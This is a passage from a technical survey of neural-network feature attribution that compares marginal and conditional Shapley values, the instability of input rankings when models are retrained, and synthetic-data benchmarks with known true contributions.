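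Forecasters with identical forecasts can therefore have different explanations. Suppose two inputs are exact copies of each other, and three linear forecasters give them weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). On a day when both copies equal 1, all three forecast 1. Their marginal Shapley values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4), but their conditional values are all (0.5, 0.5). Gradients differ in the same way as the marginal values because, even when computed on data from real days, they measure the effect of changing one copy without the other.

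Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that marginal Shapley values can hide a model's reliance on an input. The data manifold is the set of input combinations that can really occur. If the other inputs determine a person's sex, a developer can replace sex in any model's formula with a function of those inputs. The new model makes the same predictions for real people, but its marginal Shapley value for sex is zero.

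In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The modified network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks. A bank or regulator that checked only marginal values could wrongly conclude that the modified network had stopped treating men and women differently.

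Frye and colleagues' other main test used 10,000 artificial data points with 20 inputs, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1 percent of the points, the first five inputs followed the opposite value. A model identified these outliers perfectly, and an explanation counted as correct if those five inputs had the five largest Shapley values. The marginal version failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional version failed far less often. The marginal version filled in inputs from unrelated points, which created many artificial outliers, and it then compared the real outlier with them.

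This is strong evidence that marginal values can fail to identify what is unusual about a data point, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the model, because the correct answers came from how the data were made, not from the model's calculations.

Integrated gradients may be less exposed to the problem. The straight line from the average day to a day when both inputs are up passes only through days when both are up by less. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make a similar comparison for images in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The path from a black image to a photograph contains darker versions of the photograph, while a Shapley calculation with the same baseline uses versions with some pixels blacked out. But even along a plausible path, each gradient measures the effect of changing one input alone.

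### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

Both versions satisfy Shapley's original conditions for dividing the value v among the inputs. Those conditions don't specify how v should treat missing inputs, so we can't use them to decide which version is right.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make a causal argument for marginal values. They distinguish the actual oil price from the number passed to the forecaster. The input numbers cause the forecast, and we can change any of them without changing the others, however oil and energy shares are related in the world. Setting the inputs in S and drawing the others from their usual joint distribution gives exactly the marginal v(S). This requires no knowledge of how the market works, because the only causal system involved is the program.

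On this view, a method is wrong if it gives credit to an input the model doesn't use. Janzing and colleagues use f = x1 with an identical second input as a counterexample to conditional values. They also tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements, and found that marginal values were closer than conditional values to the true contributions. But they defined an input's true contribution as its weight times its distance from its average, which is the same as its marginal value in a linear model. The results therefore reflect this definition more than they support it.

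Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from a condition they call Dummy, which requires that an input with no effect on the model's output get no credit. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten inputs, and conditional values gave credit to all seven unused ones. An auditor who saw these values could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden input.

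They also found that the most direct way to compute conditional values can give every input the same share of the credit. This method averages the forecasts for past cases with exactly the same values of the known inputs. If every value is unique, only the case in question matches as soon as one input is known. Whichever input comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders makes the shares equal. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. Price changes with many decimal places rarely repeat, so a forecaster's data could easily have the same problem. One can match similar days instead of identical ones, but the attributions then depend on what counts as similar.

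The case for conditional values starts from what it means not to know an input. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, define v(S) as the expected forecast given the known inputs, which is also the best guess of the forecast by squared error. Somebody who knows that oil is up sharply would not guess the energy index by picking a day at random. If the inputs are jointly normal, with means μ and covariances Σ, the expected values of the missing inputs M given the known inputs S are

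μM + ΣMS ΣSS⁻¹ (xS − μS).

With two standardised inputs, this is ρ times the known input, as in the example. Aas and colleagues tested their methods on models with three inputs whose correlations ranged from 0 to 0.98. When the inputs were normal and the model linear, KernelSHAP, a widely used algorithm that assumes independence, was less accurate than every alternative once ρ exceeded 0.05. The experiment measured accuracy as closeness to the true conditional values, so it doesn't settle the dispute either. But it does show that marginal values approximate conditional ones badly, even at low correlations.

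Frye and colleagues add that conditional values describe how a model behaves on the kinds of inputs it has been tested on. They also say that as a model approaches the best possible one, its conditional v(S) approaches the best prediction from the inputs in S alone. To check this, they predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of inputs and calculated Shapley values from the models' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten inputs.

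The same check works exactly for the forecaster f = x1. Retrained models explain all of the variance when they have oil and 81 percent when they have only the index, which gives Shapley values of 0.595 for oil and 0.405 for the index. Multiplying each day's conditional values by that day's target and averaging over all days gives the same two numbers. The credit for the index therefore measures how useful the index would be to a forecaster that might not have oil, rather than how this forecaster works.

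Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a "catch-22". Marginal values depend on the model's behaviour at unrealistic inputs, while conditional values require many additional estimates of how the inputs are related. There may be one estimate for every possible set of known inputs, or about 10⁴⁸ for a forecaster with 160 inputs. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are generally unsuitable as measures of importance, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

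Chen and colleagues argued the same year that each version suits a different purpose. They called marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and their loan and gene experiments supported this distinction. They also found that changing the model can have some of the same effect as changing the version. When they replaced the lasso in the gene experiment with an elastic net, even marginal values spread credit over correlated genes, because the elastic net had spread its weight over them.

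In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) dispute the second label, since a conditional value depends on the model as well as the data. Their objection is reasonable because if a network has learned a poor forecast, its conditional values describe how information about the inputs relates to that forecast, not to the target.

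Michiels and colleagues give the example of f = x1 in two settings. In court, x1 is a previous conviction and x2 is race, and a defendant needs to know that the model doesn't use race. In a hospital, x1 is a high heart rate and x2 is obesity, and a patient may want to know that obesity matters through heart rate. The hospital example is not fully convincing, because a correlation between obesity and heart rate doesn't establish that losing weight would lower the risk. They accept that causal knowledge would be better but note that it is often unavailable.

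One proposal is to report both kinds of information by splitting each conditional value into a direct part and a part that comes from dependence between inputs. For the oil forecaster, the index's 0.45 is entirely due to dependence, so a trader who saw the split would know not to read it as a sign that the model uses the index. Oil's 0.55 is entirely direct but is less than its marginal value of 1, so the direct parts differ from the marginal explanation.

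Rozenfeld rejects conditional values because the calculation treats whichever input comes first in the order as though it determined the other, so oil determines the index in some orders and the index determines oil in others. The Shapley value averages these incompatible cases, and Rozenfeld concludes that it turns correlation into causation. By contrast, he regards the unrealistic combinations in marginal values as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation. His objection to conditional values is decisive against anyone who reads them as effects, but it has less force if the reader only wants to know what each input reveals about the forecast, since that question involves no causal direction.

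A compromise is to change inputs as the marginal version does but count only realistic combinations. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) defines v(S) as the average forecast after setting the inputs in S, restricted to combinations inside a region Z that contains the plausible data. This protects the explanation from the model's odd behaviour outside Z, but it gives some credit to inputs the model doesn't use. In the oil example, let Z contain all days on which the two inputs differ by less than three times their usual gap. The index then gets about 0.28, compared with 0 in the marginal version and 0.45 in the conditional version. A wider region would bring the number closer to 0 but include less realistic combinations.

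By July 2026, Sarpong and Commey no longer treated the disagreement as one that a better algorithm could resolve. In their taxonomy, which of two attributions is correct usually depends on which conditions one wants an attribution to satisfy. That seems right for the choice between marginal and conditional values. Marginal values are better for checking which inputs a forecaster uses, provided it doesn't behave too erratically on unusual combinations of inputs. Conditional values are better for learning which inputs carry information about its forecasts. Neither identifies what drives the market, since that requires assumptions about cause and effect.

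### What common software computes

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP in 2017 using conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that the inputs were independent, which gives marginal values. As a result, SHAP values are sometimes defined as conditional but computed as marginal. Kumar and colleagues list KernelSHAP as an algorithm with this mismatch.

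Most of the common algorithms for neural networks follow the marginal approach. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, does so by default. DeepSHAP, a faster approximation for deep networks, also fills in missing values from background data without regard to the known inputs. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. The modeller usually has to supply the background data, and the attributions depend on that choice too. For example, attributions computed with the past month as background may differ greatly from those computed with the past ten years.

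TreeSHAP, which explains models built from decision trees, offers both marginal and conditional values. Its conditional option is a rough approximation based on how the training data passed through the trees. In the drug-use test, Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's results were close to the marginal values and did not match the conditional ones. TreeSHAP also gives no credit to an input that the trees never use, whereas a true conditional value can.

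Computing conditional values for a neural forecaster therefore usually takes extra work. Aas and colleagues released shapr, an R package that estimates them from normal distributions or from similar past cases. Frye and colleagues instead trained a second network to reproduce the original network's outputs with some inputs hidden. In their survey, Chen and colleagues consider this one of the more promising approaches, but Taufiq and colleagues warn that the second network can be harder to train than the original. Its accuracy is also hard to check on market data, because nobody knows the true conditional expectations.

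## Why the ranking of correlated inputs changes when a network is retrained

Retraining the oil-share forecaster on the same data from another random start can cause the energy-share index to replace crude oil at the top of the ranking. Both rankings can be correct, because training can divide the weight between redundant inputs differently each time.

*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) notes that simple and complex models for forecasting market volatility (how much a price fluctuates) often reach accuracies that statistical tests can't tell apart. Training even a single network design involves several sources of randomness. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), which examines how the SHAP ranks of biological molecules vary between training runs, lists the starting weights, dropout and the random choice of examples for each training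 step.

### Three demands on a ranking

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can meet three demands at once:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one input above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in the model, and it does so for every model.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for all models.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of inputs, without ties.

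The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which here means that one model gives crude oil a larger attribution than the index and another model does the reverse. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, so suppose it places oil above the index. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models. But a faithful ranking must place the index above oil for the model that gives the index the larger attribution, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places the index above oil instead, the other model produces the same contradiction.

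Lean, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof, confirmed that the theorem follows from the Rashomon property alone. The result is therefore certain, but it is close to a restatement of its assumption. Its practical importance depends on when that assumption holds.

The ranking of two correlated inputs can change when a network is retrained if the inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would leave all the statistical relations in the data unchanged. If a network relies more on one of them, exchanging the first-layer weights of the two inputs produces a network with the same expected error but with the two attributions swapped. If the training procedure also treats the inputs alike, each order should appear in half of all training runs, so any fixed ranking will be wrong for about half of the networks.

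Crude oil and an energy index are not interchangeable in this strict sense. Caraker and colleagues state one version of their result for any correlation above zero, but their argument for it relies on the inputs being interchangeable. For other inputs, the frequency of reversals depends on how large the average difference in attribution is relative to its variation across retrainings. Let Δ be the gap between the two inputs' average attributions over many retrainings, and let σ be the standard deviation of the difference between their attributions. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of models with the less common order is Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. That share is 50 percent when Δ is zero, 16 percent when Δ equals σ and 2 percent when Δ is twice σ.

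The same formula applies to fits on different samples of data. In the earlier linear example with ρ = 0.95 and 1,000 days of data, the true difference between the weights was 1, and its estimate had a standard error of 0.87. About one sample in eight would therefore rank the useless input above the useful one, even if the model were fully trained.

### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem concerns only the order of the inputs, which can flip even when their attribution values barely change. For example, two linear forecasters might have weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) on inputs with a correlation of 0.9. On a day when both inputs equal 1, the marginal Shapley values equal the weights, so switching from the first forecaster to the second moves 0.4 of the credit from one input to the other. The conditional Shapley values are (0.52, 0.48) for the first forecaster and (0.48, 0.52)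 for the second. The ranking flips under both methods, but someone looking at the conditional values would probably treat the inputs as tied.

Caraker and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to conditional values when the two inputs have equal effects. This is true of near-copies, as the example shows, but not of exact copies, whose conditional values are always equal, so no two models can rank them in opposite orders. Their experiment is weak evidence on this point because it used a SHAP option that, as they acknowledge, does not compute conditional values exactly.

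The theorem does not imply that any single explanation is wrong. A model that stays in use unchanged keeps its ranking, and repeating the same training procedure on the same data with the same random seed reproduces it. Rankings can differ when somebody retrains the model, audits it by training a second one, or compares it with a competitor. Fixing the seed does not keep rankings stable once the data change. In the paper's experiments, 50 models trained with the same seed on different 80 percent subsamples of one dataset gave unstable rankings for 45 pairs of inputs, compared with 67 pairs when only the randomness inside training varied.

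The paper also derives exact ratios for how strongly a model favours one of two correlated inputs, but these apply to boosted trees. Such a model sums many small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree uses oil, the index can add only what it doesn't share with oil, so later trees tend to use oil again. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, studies this effect in detail. In an idealised calculation, the favoured input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, or 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9. At that correlation, trained models used the favoured input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth.

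Caraker and colleagues give only a conditional argument for neural networks, which have no first tree. If training leaves one input dominant in each correlated group, and any member of the group can end up dominant, then the rankings of different networks must conflict. How often this happens has to be measured.

### How often the rankings of networks flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which contain 30 measurements for each of 569 cases. Many of the measurements are nearly redundant. For example, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98. The 30 measurements form 435 pairs, and the researchers counted a pair as unstable if its flip rate was above 10 percent.

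| What varied | Unstable pairs | Flip rate of worst perimeter and worst area |
|---|---|---|
| Network (20 networks) | 380 (87%) | 40% |
| XGBoost model (50 models) | 162 (37%) | 48% |
| SHAP's background data, 50 cases | 47 (11%) | 0% |
| SHAP's background data, 200 cases | 18 (4%) | 0% |

XGBoost is a common program for boosted trees. The last two rows check the explanation method, using 20 runs of KernelSHAP on one network with different background samples. KernelSHAP's output can vary even when the network does not, because it depends on which background data are drawn. This variation is far too small to explain the result for the networks, and it never reversed the order of the two redundant measurements.

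The paper uses "flip rate" for both the share of model pairs that disagree about the order of two inputs and the share of models that have the less common order. If 5 of 20 models disagree with the other 15, the first rate is 39 percent and the second is 25 percent. The network results appear to use the share of models, so an unstable pair of inputs is one on which at least three of the 20 networks disagreed with the rest.

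The 87 percent probably overstates the effect of the random start alone. Each model in the main experiments used its own split of the data into training and test cases, and the authors warn that this mixes differences between models with differences between test sets. They corrected for this only with XGBoost, where giving all the models the same training and test data reduced the unstable pairs from 37 to 23 percent.

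Correlation cannot be the whole explanation either. About 69 percent of the 435 pairs lie within a correlated group, as the authors define the groups, so at least 18 percent of all pairs were unstable in the networks despite lying outside any group. The comparison with XGBoost is also uneven, because SHAP can compute exact values for trees but has to estimate them for networks. The authors suggest this as one reason for the gap, along with the larger number of near-optimal networks and the way networks spread information over many units.

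The instability also occurs with permutation importance. In a separate comparison on the same data, 180 pairs were unstable across XGBoost models under SHAP and 396 under permutation importance, with 175 pairs unstable under both.

These figures average importance over many cases, but users often want the reason for one prediction. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan decisions with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 XGBoost models. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. The main reason a trader sees for a forecast could likewise change each time the model is retrained.

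### When correlated inputs keep their order

Caraker and colleagues got the opposite result with 32,581 loans from the US lending platform Lending Club. Three pairs of inputs had correlations of at least 0.5, including the borrower's age and the length of their credit history, at 0.86, but none of the pairs was unstable. Age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as credit history, and the random differences between models were far too small to reverse that order.

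In the breast cancer data, mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2 percent of the time because one is clearly more important. The ranking of two inputs is therefore most likely to flip when they are highly correlated and similarly important. This was tested on synthetic data by varying the correlation between two inputs and the difference between their true effects. The table shows some of the flip rates across XGBoost models.

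| Correlation | Equal effects | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

(With a small, even number of models, an equal split produces a rate slightly above 50 percent.)

The ranking of two inputs with equal effects flips half the time, even at a moderate correlation. At higher correlations, chance can hide larger differences in effect. The exact thresholds are doubtful because the paper's results conflict. A second test at ρ = 0.9 found no flips once the difference reached 0.2, but this table lists 48 percent.

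A further survey covered 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models trained on each. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of inputs had a correlation above 0.5, and in 52 of those, the order of at least one such pair flipped more than 10 percent of the time. No instability was detected in the other 19, but 20 models are too few to detect many borderline cases.

For a network that forecasts a share's closing price tomorrow, the latest close is probably so much more informative than any other input that it will still rank first after retraining. The order of crude oil, the energy index and the dollar below it is much less certain.

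### Time series

Forecasters often receive several versions of one series, such as today's price and its average over the past week. Caraker and colleagues simulated this case with five series in which each value depends partly on the one before. They derived 30 inputs from these series, some by averaging over a moving window, and trained 50 XGBoost models. Of 30 pairs of inputs derived from the same series, eight had flip rates above 10 percent. The least stable pair, a series and its five-step moving average, had a correlation of 0.996 and a flip rate of 51 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

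But pairs of inputs from different series flipped more often, at a mean rate of 13 to 14 percent, compared with 9 percent for pairs from the same series. This doesn't fit a simple account in which more correlation means more flips. This may be because many of the 30 inputs hardly mattered, so small random differences decided their order whether or not they were correlated. The experiment used trees, and networks may behave differently.

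A dataset of Taiwanese credit-card customers is a closer match to a window of past prices, because its inputs include each customer's bills for six consecutive months, with correlations as high as 0.95. Even when the attributions of 25 models were averaged, the order of the bills for months 5 and 6 flipped 16 percent of the time. In a forecaster that uses 40 days of prices, a claim that the price 12 days ago mattered more than the price 13 days ago would deserve similar suspicion.

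Regular retraining can also move a ranking further and further from the original. In a simulation with correlations of 0.9, a model was retrained 50 times, with a little noise added to the data each time. The rank correlation with the original, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by round 50.

Equally accurate forecasters may disagree about the forecast as well as the reasons for it. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 neural architectures on 11 datasets and found that models with nearly the same error often predicted quite different paths, including changes in opposite directions. This is possible because an average error puts little limit on when the errors occur or what shape each forecast has. The study did not measure attributions, but Shapley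 values add up to the difference between a forecast and the model's average forecast. If one model forecasts well above its average and another well below, their explanations must differ too.

### Averaging over retrained models

One remedy is to train many models from different starting points and average their attributions. In the earlier example, two linear forecasters with identical inputs ended at weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.25, 0.75). On a day when both inputs equal 1, their average attributions are 0.475 and 0.525, much closer to each other than in either forecaster. Caraker and colleagues' version of this method, DASH, averages the absolute SHAP values of M independently trained models. It doesn't change the forecasts, because the model in use stays the same.

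The variance of the average over M models falls in proportion to 1/M. Keeping the probability of the wrong order below 5 percent requires at least 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the gap between two inputs and σ is the standard deviation of their difference, both estimated from a trial run of about five models. A gap of 0.5σ requires 11 models, and a gap of 0.15σ, as for worst perimeter and worst area, requires about 120.

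Averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate on synthetic data. The rate fell from 48 percent to under 1 percent in one experiment with a correlation of 0.9, and from 19 to about 4 percent in another with fewer inputs and less data. Recomputing the SHAP values of a single model on resampled data had no such effect, because it reduces only the noise in the explanation.

The hardest breast cancer pair was much more stubborn:

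| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The flip rate of zero for averages of 50 models is weaker evidence than it appears, because only 50 models were trained and there was no second average to compare with the first. By the paper's own formula, an average of 50 newly trained models would still put the pair in the less common order about 14 percent of the time. The summary's claim that averaging 25 models brings the flip rate below 1 percent is therefore too optimistic for real data with closely matched inputs.

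If two inputs are exactly equally important, training more networks will not settle their order. The gap between their average attributions shrinks as the number of networks, M, grows, but which one is slightly ahead remains a matter of chance. It is sensible to report a tie, which makes the ranking more stable but less complete. To identify ties, Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two attributions by its standard error and declare a tie if the result is below 1.96. Suppose that, over 25 networks, oil's attribution exceeds the index's by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√25 = 0.02, so the ratio is 1 and the inputs are tied. With an average difference of 0.06, the ratio would be 3 and oil would rank first.

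The method can be used with networks as well as trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* describes software that accepts attributions from any source, including integrated gradients and SHAP values for neural networks. The method requires training extra models, which may take considerable compute for a large forecaster.

A more basic drawback is that an average over 25 networks describes what such networks tend to learn from the data, while the trader's forecasts come from only one of them. If that network happens to rely almost entirely on the energy index, the average will hide this, and the trader may not notice when the index becomes unreliable. When someone needs to examine a particular model, the authors recommend reporting that model's SHAP values beside the average, with a warning that those values are unstable.

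### Measuring drift when redundant inputs are merged

Flip rates measure changes in the ranking of inputs. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a metric for changes in the attributions themselves. They make a change that should have little effect, then measure the drift, which is the average distance between the old and new attributions. The reliability score is 1/(1 + drift), so it is 1 if the attributions stay the same and approaches 0 as the drift grows. One version of the score compares training checkpoints or retrained models, and another tests redundancy.

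For the redundancy test, they add a noisy copy of an input xi:

xj = αxi + √(1 − α²) Z,

where Z is independent noise. If xi and Z are standardised, α is the correlation between the copy and the original. They then merge the two by deleting xj and replacing xi with (1 + α)xi. The drift is the distance between the attributions after the merger and the earlier attributions with the entry for xj left out, averaged over a range of α up to 1.

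In one test, Sengupta and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM that forecast electricity demand in five Norwegian zones. The redundancy drift was 0.977 for SHAP and 0.999 for integrated gradients, which gives reliability scores of about 0.51 and 0.50. They conclude that redundancy is a major weakness of both methods.

However, the definition counts attribution splitting as a fault even when the attributions are faithful. Suppose a linear forecaster has two inputs that are exact copies, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Each gets a credit of 0.5. After the merger, a single input with a value of 2 and a weight of 0.5 gets a credit of 1. The total credit is unchanged, but the metric compares 1 with 0.5 because it drops the deleted copy's share instead of adding it to the remaining copy's share. The drift is therefore 0.5, and the score is only 0.67.

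A high score isn't necessarily a good sign either, because, as Sengupta and colleagues point out, an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score and is useless. MCIR, the method with the best results in their comparison, has zero drift by construction. Between successive versions of the Norwegian network, randomly generated attributions had a drift of 0.44, lower than SHAP's 0.56 and integrated gradients' 0.93. Their results for another dataset include a negative drift, which is impossible for a distance. The metric may help detect changes in an explanation, but a modeller would still have to find out whether the network had changed too.

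## Tests on synthetic data where the right attribution is known

Nobody knows how much of a real share-price movement came from crude oil, so market data can't show whether an attribution is right. Researchers therefore use synthetic data. They choose a function whose contributions they can calculate, generate inputs with a set correlation, train networks to approximate the function, and compare the networks' attributions with the true contributions.

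### How such a test works

The most convenient function is a sum in which each term depends on one input:

F(x) = C1(x1) + C2(x2) + … + Cn(xn).

If every term Ci(xi) is zero when its input is zero, input i contributes Ci(xi) relative to a baseline of all zeros. For F = 2x1 + x2², with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the contributions are 2 and 9, however strongly the inputs correlate. Researchers usually draw the inputs from a multivariate normal distribution, which lets them set the correlation of every pair.

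An attribution can differ from the truth because the method misdescribes the network or because the network has learned a function other than F. Researchers try to rule out the second cause by checking for nearly perfect predictions, often an R² (the fraction of the target's variance that the network explains) above 0.99. This check is not enough when inputs are correlated, because a network can then predict almost perfectly while relying partly on an input that contributes nothing to F.

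This definition of the truth also favours marginal Shapley values over conditional ones. An input that F ignores has a true contribution of zero, which marginal values can match but conditional values usually can't. Tests with other definitions favour other methods. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) compares attributions with a benchmark that follows the causal links between four inputs, and the paper's own causal method comes closest to it. In *MCIR* (2026), a method does well if it keeps credit on a designated original input when near-duplicates are added. TreeSHAP does worse because it spreads credit over the copies. But the paper acknowledges that no method can tell statistically identical copies apart without a tie-breaking rule or outside information, so the right attribution for exact copies is a matter of convention.

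For comparison, Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated sums of 12 uncorrelated inputs and trained 200 dense networks (in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer) for each setting. With standardised inputs, integrated gradients and the Shapley-based methods correlated strongly with the true effects. Plain gradients did not, because they measure how sensitive the output is to an input rather than how much the input contributes to it. However, they separated inputs with a linear effect from inputs with no effect almost perfectly.

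Attributions can also be wrong when inputs are uncorrelated. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested five methods on artificial classification tasks with 20 uncorrelated inputs. In one nonlinear task, SHAP gave 41 percent of the credit to 15 inputs that had no influence on the labels. The error may not lie in SHAP, because the network fitted every training label, including those that random noise had changed, and may have used the irrelevant inputs to do so.

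### A two-input test from 2020

Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of correlated inputs in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*. They generated two inputs between −1 and 1, first without correlation and then with a covariance of 0.5. They gave each case a yes-or-no label using a formula that combined a cosine, a sine and the product x1x2. The cosine and sine hardly vary over this range, so the label depended almost entirely on the product. A dense network with only 255 weights learned to separate the two classes perfectly.

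Barr and colleagues found that SHAP values were lower with correlated inputs. When they kept the network trained on correlated data but gave SHAP uncorrelated background data, the values became essentially the same as in the uncorrelated case, so the network had not learned a bias from the correlation.

This happens because SHAP values measure how far a prediction is from the average prediction. When the two inputs are positively correlated, they have the same sign more often, so their product is positive more often. Suppose the network outputs 1 when the signs agree and 0 otherwise. In data generated this way, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share of same-sign cases, and therefore the average output, from one half to two thirds. The total credit in a same-sign case then falls from 0.50 to 0.33, although the network still outputs 1. Anyone who compares SHAP values between a calm market and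 one in which everything moves together could run into the same effect.

The two inputs in this experiment were not redundant, since the sign of a product depends on both. In a second experiment, Barr and colleagues added two redundant inputs, each a random weighted sum of the original two, and two inputs of pure noise. This time the correlation had a large effect on the SHAP values, and adding up the separate parts of the explanation did not recover the original values. Barr and colleagues leave open whether the network had learned a different function or SHAP had described it badly.

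### The sea-temperature benchmark

Much larger tests came from climate science, where maps of sea temperature contain hundreds of correlated inputs. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of 458 grid cells, with the same correlations as observed temperatures. Each cell contributed to the target through its own piecewise linear function, with five points where its slope could change. A dense network with six hidden layers explained just over 99 percent of the target's variance in new data, compared with 65 percent for linear regression.

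Mamalakis and colleagues scored each explanation by the correlation across cells between its attributions and the true contributions. The best methods, which included input times gradient and integrated gradients, averaged about 0.8, and plain gradients averaged about zero. The attributions were therefore clearly imperfect even though the network's predictions were nearly perfect. Because the experiment used only one level of correlation between inputs, it could not show how much of the error in the attributions was due to that correlation.

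Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, varied the correlation between the inputs. Their maps had 460 ocean cells. Starting from the observed correlation matrix, they made nine increasingly correlated versions, each a weighted average of the previous version and a matrix in which every correlation is 1. The weight on that matrix rose from 0.1 in the first version to 0.9 in the ninth, so two cells with no correlation in the observations have a correlation of 0.10 in the first version, 0.70 in the fourth, 0.94 in the sixth and more than 0.999 in the ninth.

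At each level they generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps. On each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 networks in all. They then explained 100 training maps and 100 held-out maps per network with input times gradient and KernelSHAP, using plain gradients as a check. KernelSHAP had to run the network 10,000 times per map before its results stopped changing between attempts. They also tried LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction, but dropped it because its agreement with the true attributions was practically zero.

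### Average agreement and its spread

With 1,000 training maps, average agreement with the true attribution did not fall as correlation rose. It improved at first, probably because the target became easier to learn when the inputs moved together. But the spread grew considerably, especially at the sixth level, where it rose sharply. Many attributions were then closer to the truth than at low correlation, while others were much further from it. The average is therefore a poor guide to how accurately one prediction from one trained network can be explained.

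With a million maps, the attributions closely matched the truth at every level of correlation. A forecaster of daily prices can't get nearly that much data, since a million trading days would take about 4,000 years. Ten years of daily prices provide about 2,500 examples, close to the smallest dataset in the experiment. Those examples are probably also less informative than 2,500 artificial maps, because the artificial target contained no noise, whereas most of a share's daily movement is noise to a forecaster.

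Krell and colleagues next tested whether the spread came from the networks or the explanations. In one check of faithfulness, repeated 30 times for each map, they set 50 randomly chosen cells to zero and compared the change in the prediction with the sum of those cells' attributions. In another, they changed one cell at a time to each of five values. As correlation increased, both scores rose slightly at first and then stayed roughly level. They concluded that the attributions still described the networks correctly but that the networks had learned different functions.

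That conclusion is consistent with the arithmetic for nearly identical inputs and with the rankings that flip when models are retrained on medical and credit data. However, the faithfulness checks, like KernelSHAP itself, change some cells without changing their highly correlated neighbours, so they test the network mostly on unrealistic maps.

Attributions also became less concentrated as correlation rose, so a reader would have to look at more cells to account for the same share of a prediction. Concentration was measured with the Gini index, which is 0 when every input has equal credit and close to 1 when a few inputs have nearly all of it. Krell and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned more complex functions that drew on many cells. Part of the change may have come from the true contributions, because no cell can stand out as unusually warm when all have nearly the same temperature.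 In a linear function with many normally distributed inputs and weights, the Gini index of the true contributions is about 0.57 if the inputs are independent and 0.41 if they are identical.

The true contributions are unknown in real applications, so Krell and colleagues looked for a substitute. They found that the more closely the ten networks' attributions for a map agreed with each other, the more closely they matched the true contributions. The relation was roughly linear, which suggests that a practical way to check attributions is to retrain the network a few times and compare them.

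If networks trained from different random starts give conflicting attributions, at least one must be wrong about the world. But networks can also agree on a wrong answer, because early stopping or weight decay can lead them all to the same wrong division of credit, as in the earlier linear example with ρ = 0.95. Comparing networks worked well in the sea-temperature experiment partly because their errors differed from one random start to another.

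### Merging neighbouring cells

If retrained networks differ mainly in how they divide credit among neighbouring cells, the total attribution for a small block of cells should be more reliable than the attribution for any single cell. Krell and colleagues tested this with KernelSHAP on four of the ten networks, using square blocks that ranged from single cells to 8×8. Agreement with the true attribution rose substantially from single cells to 2×2 blocks, and the gain tended to be larger in the more strongly correlated datasets.

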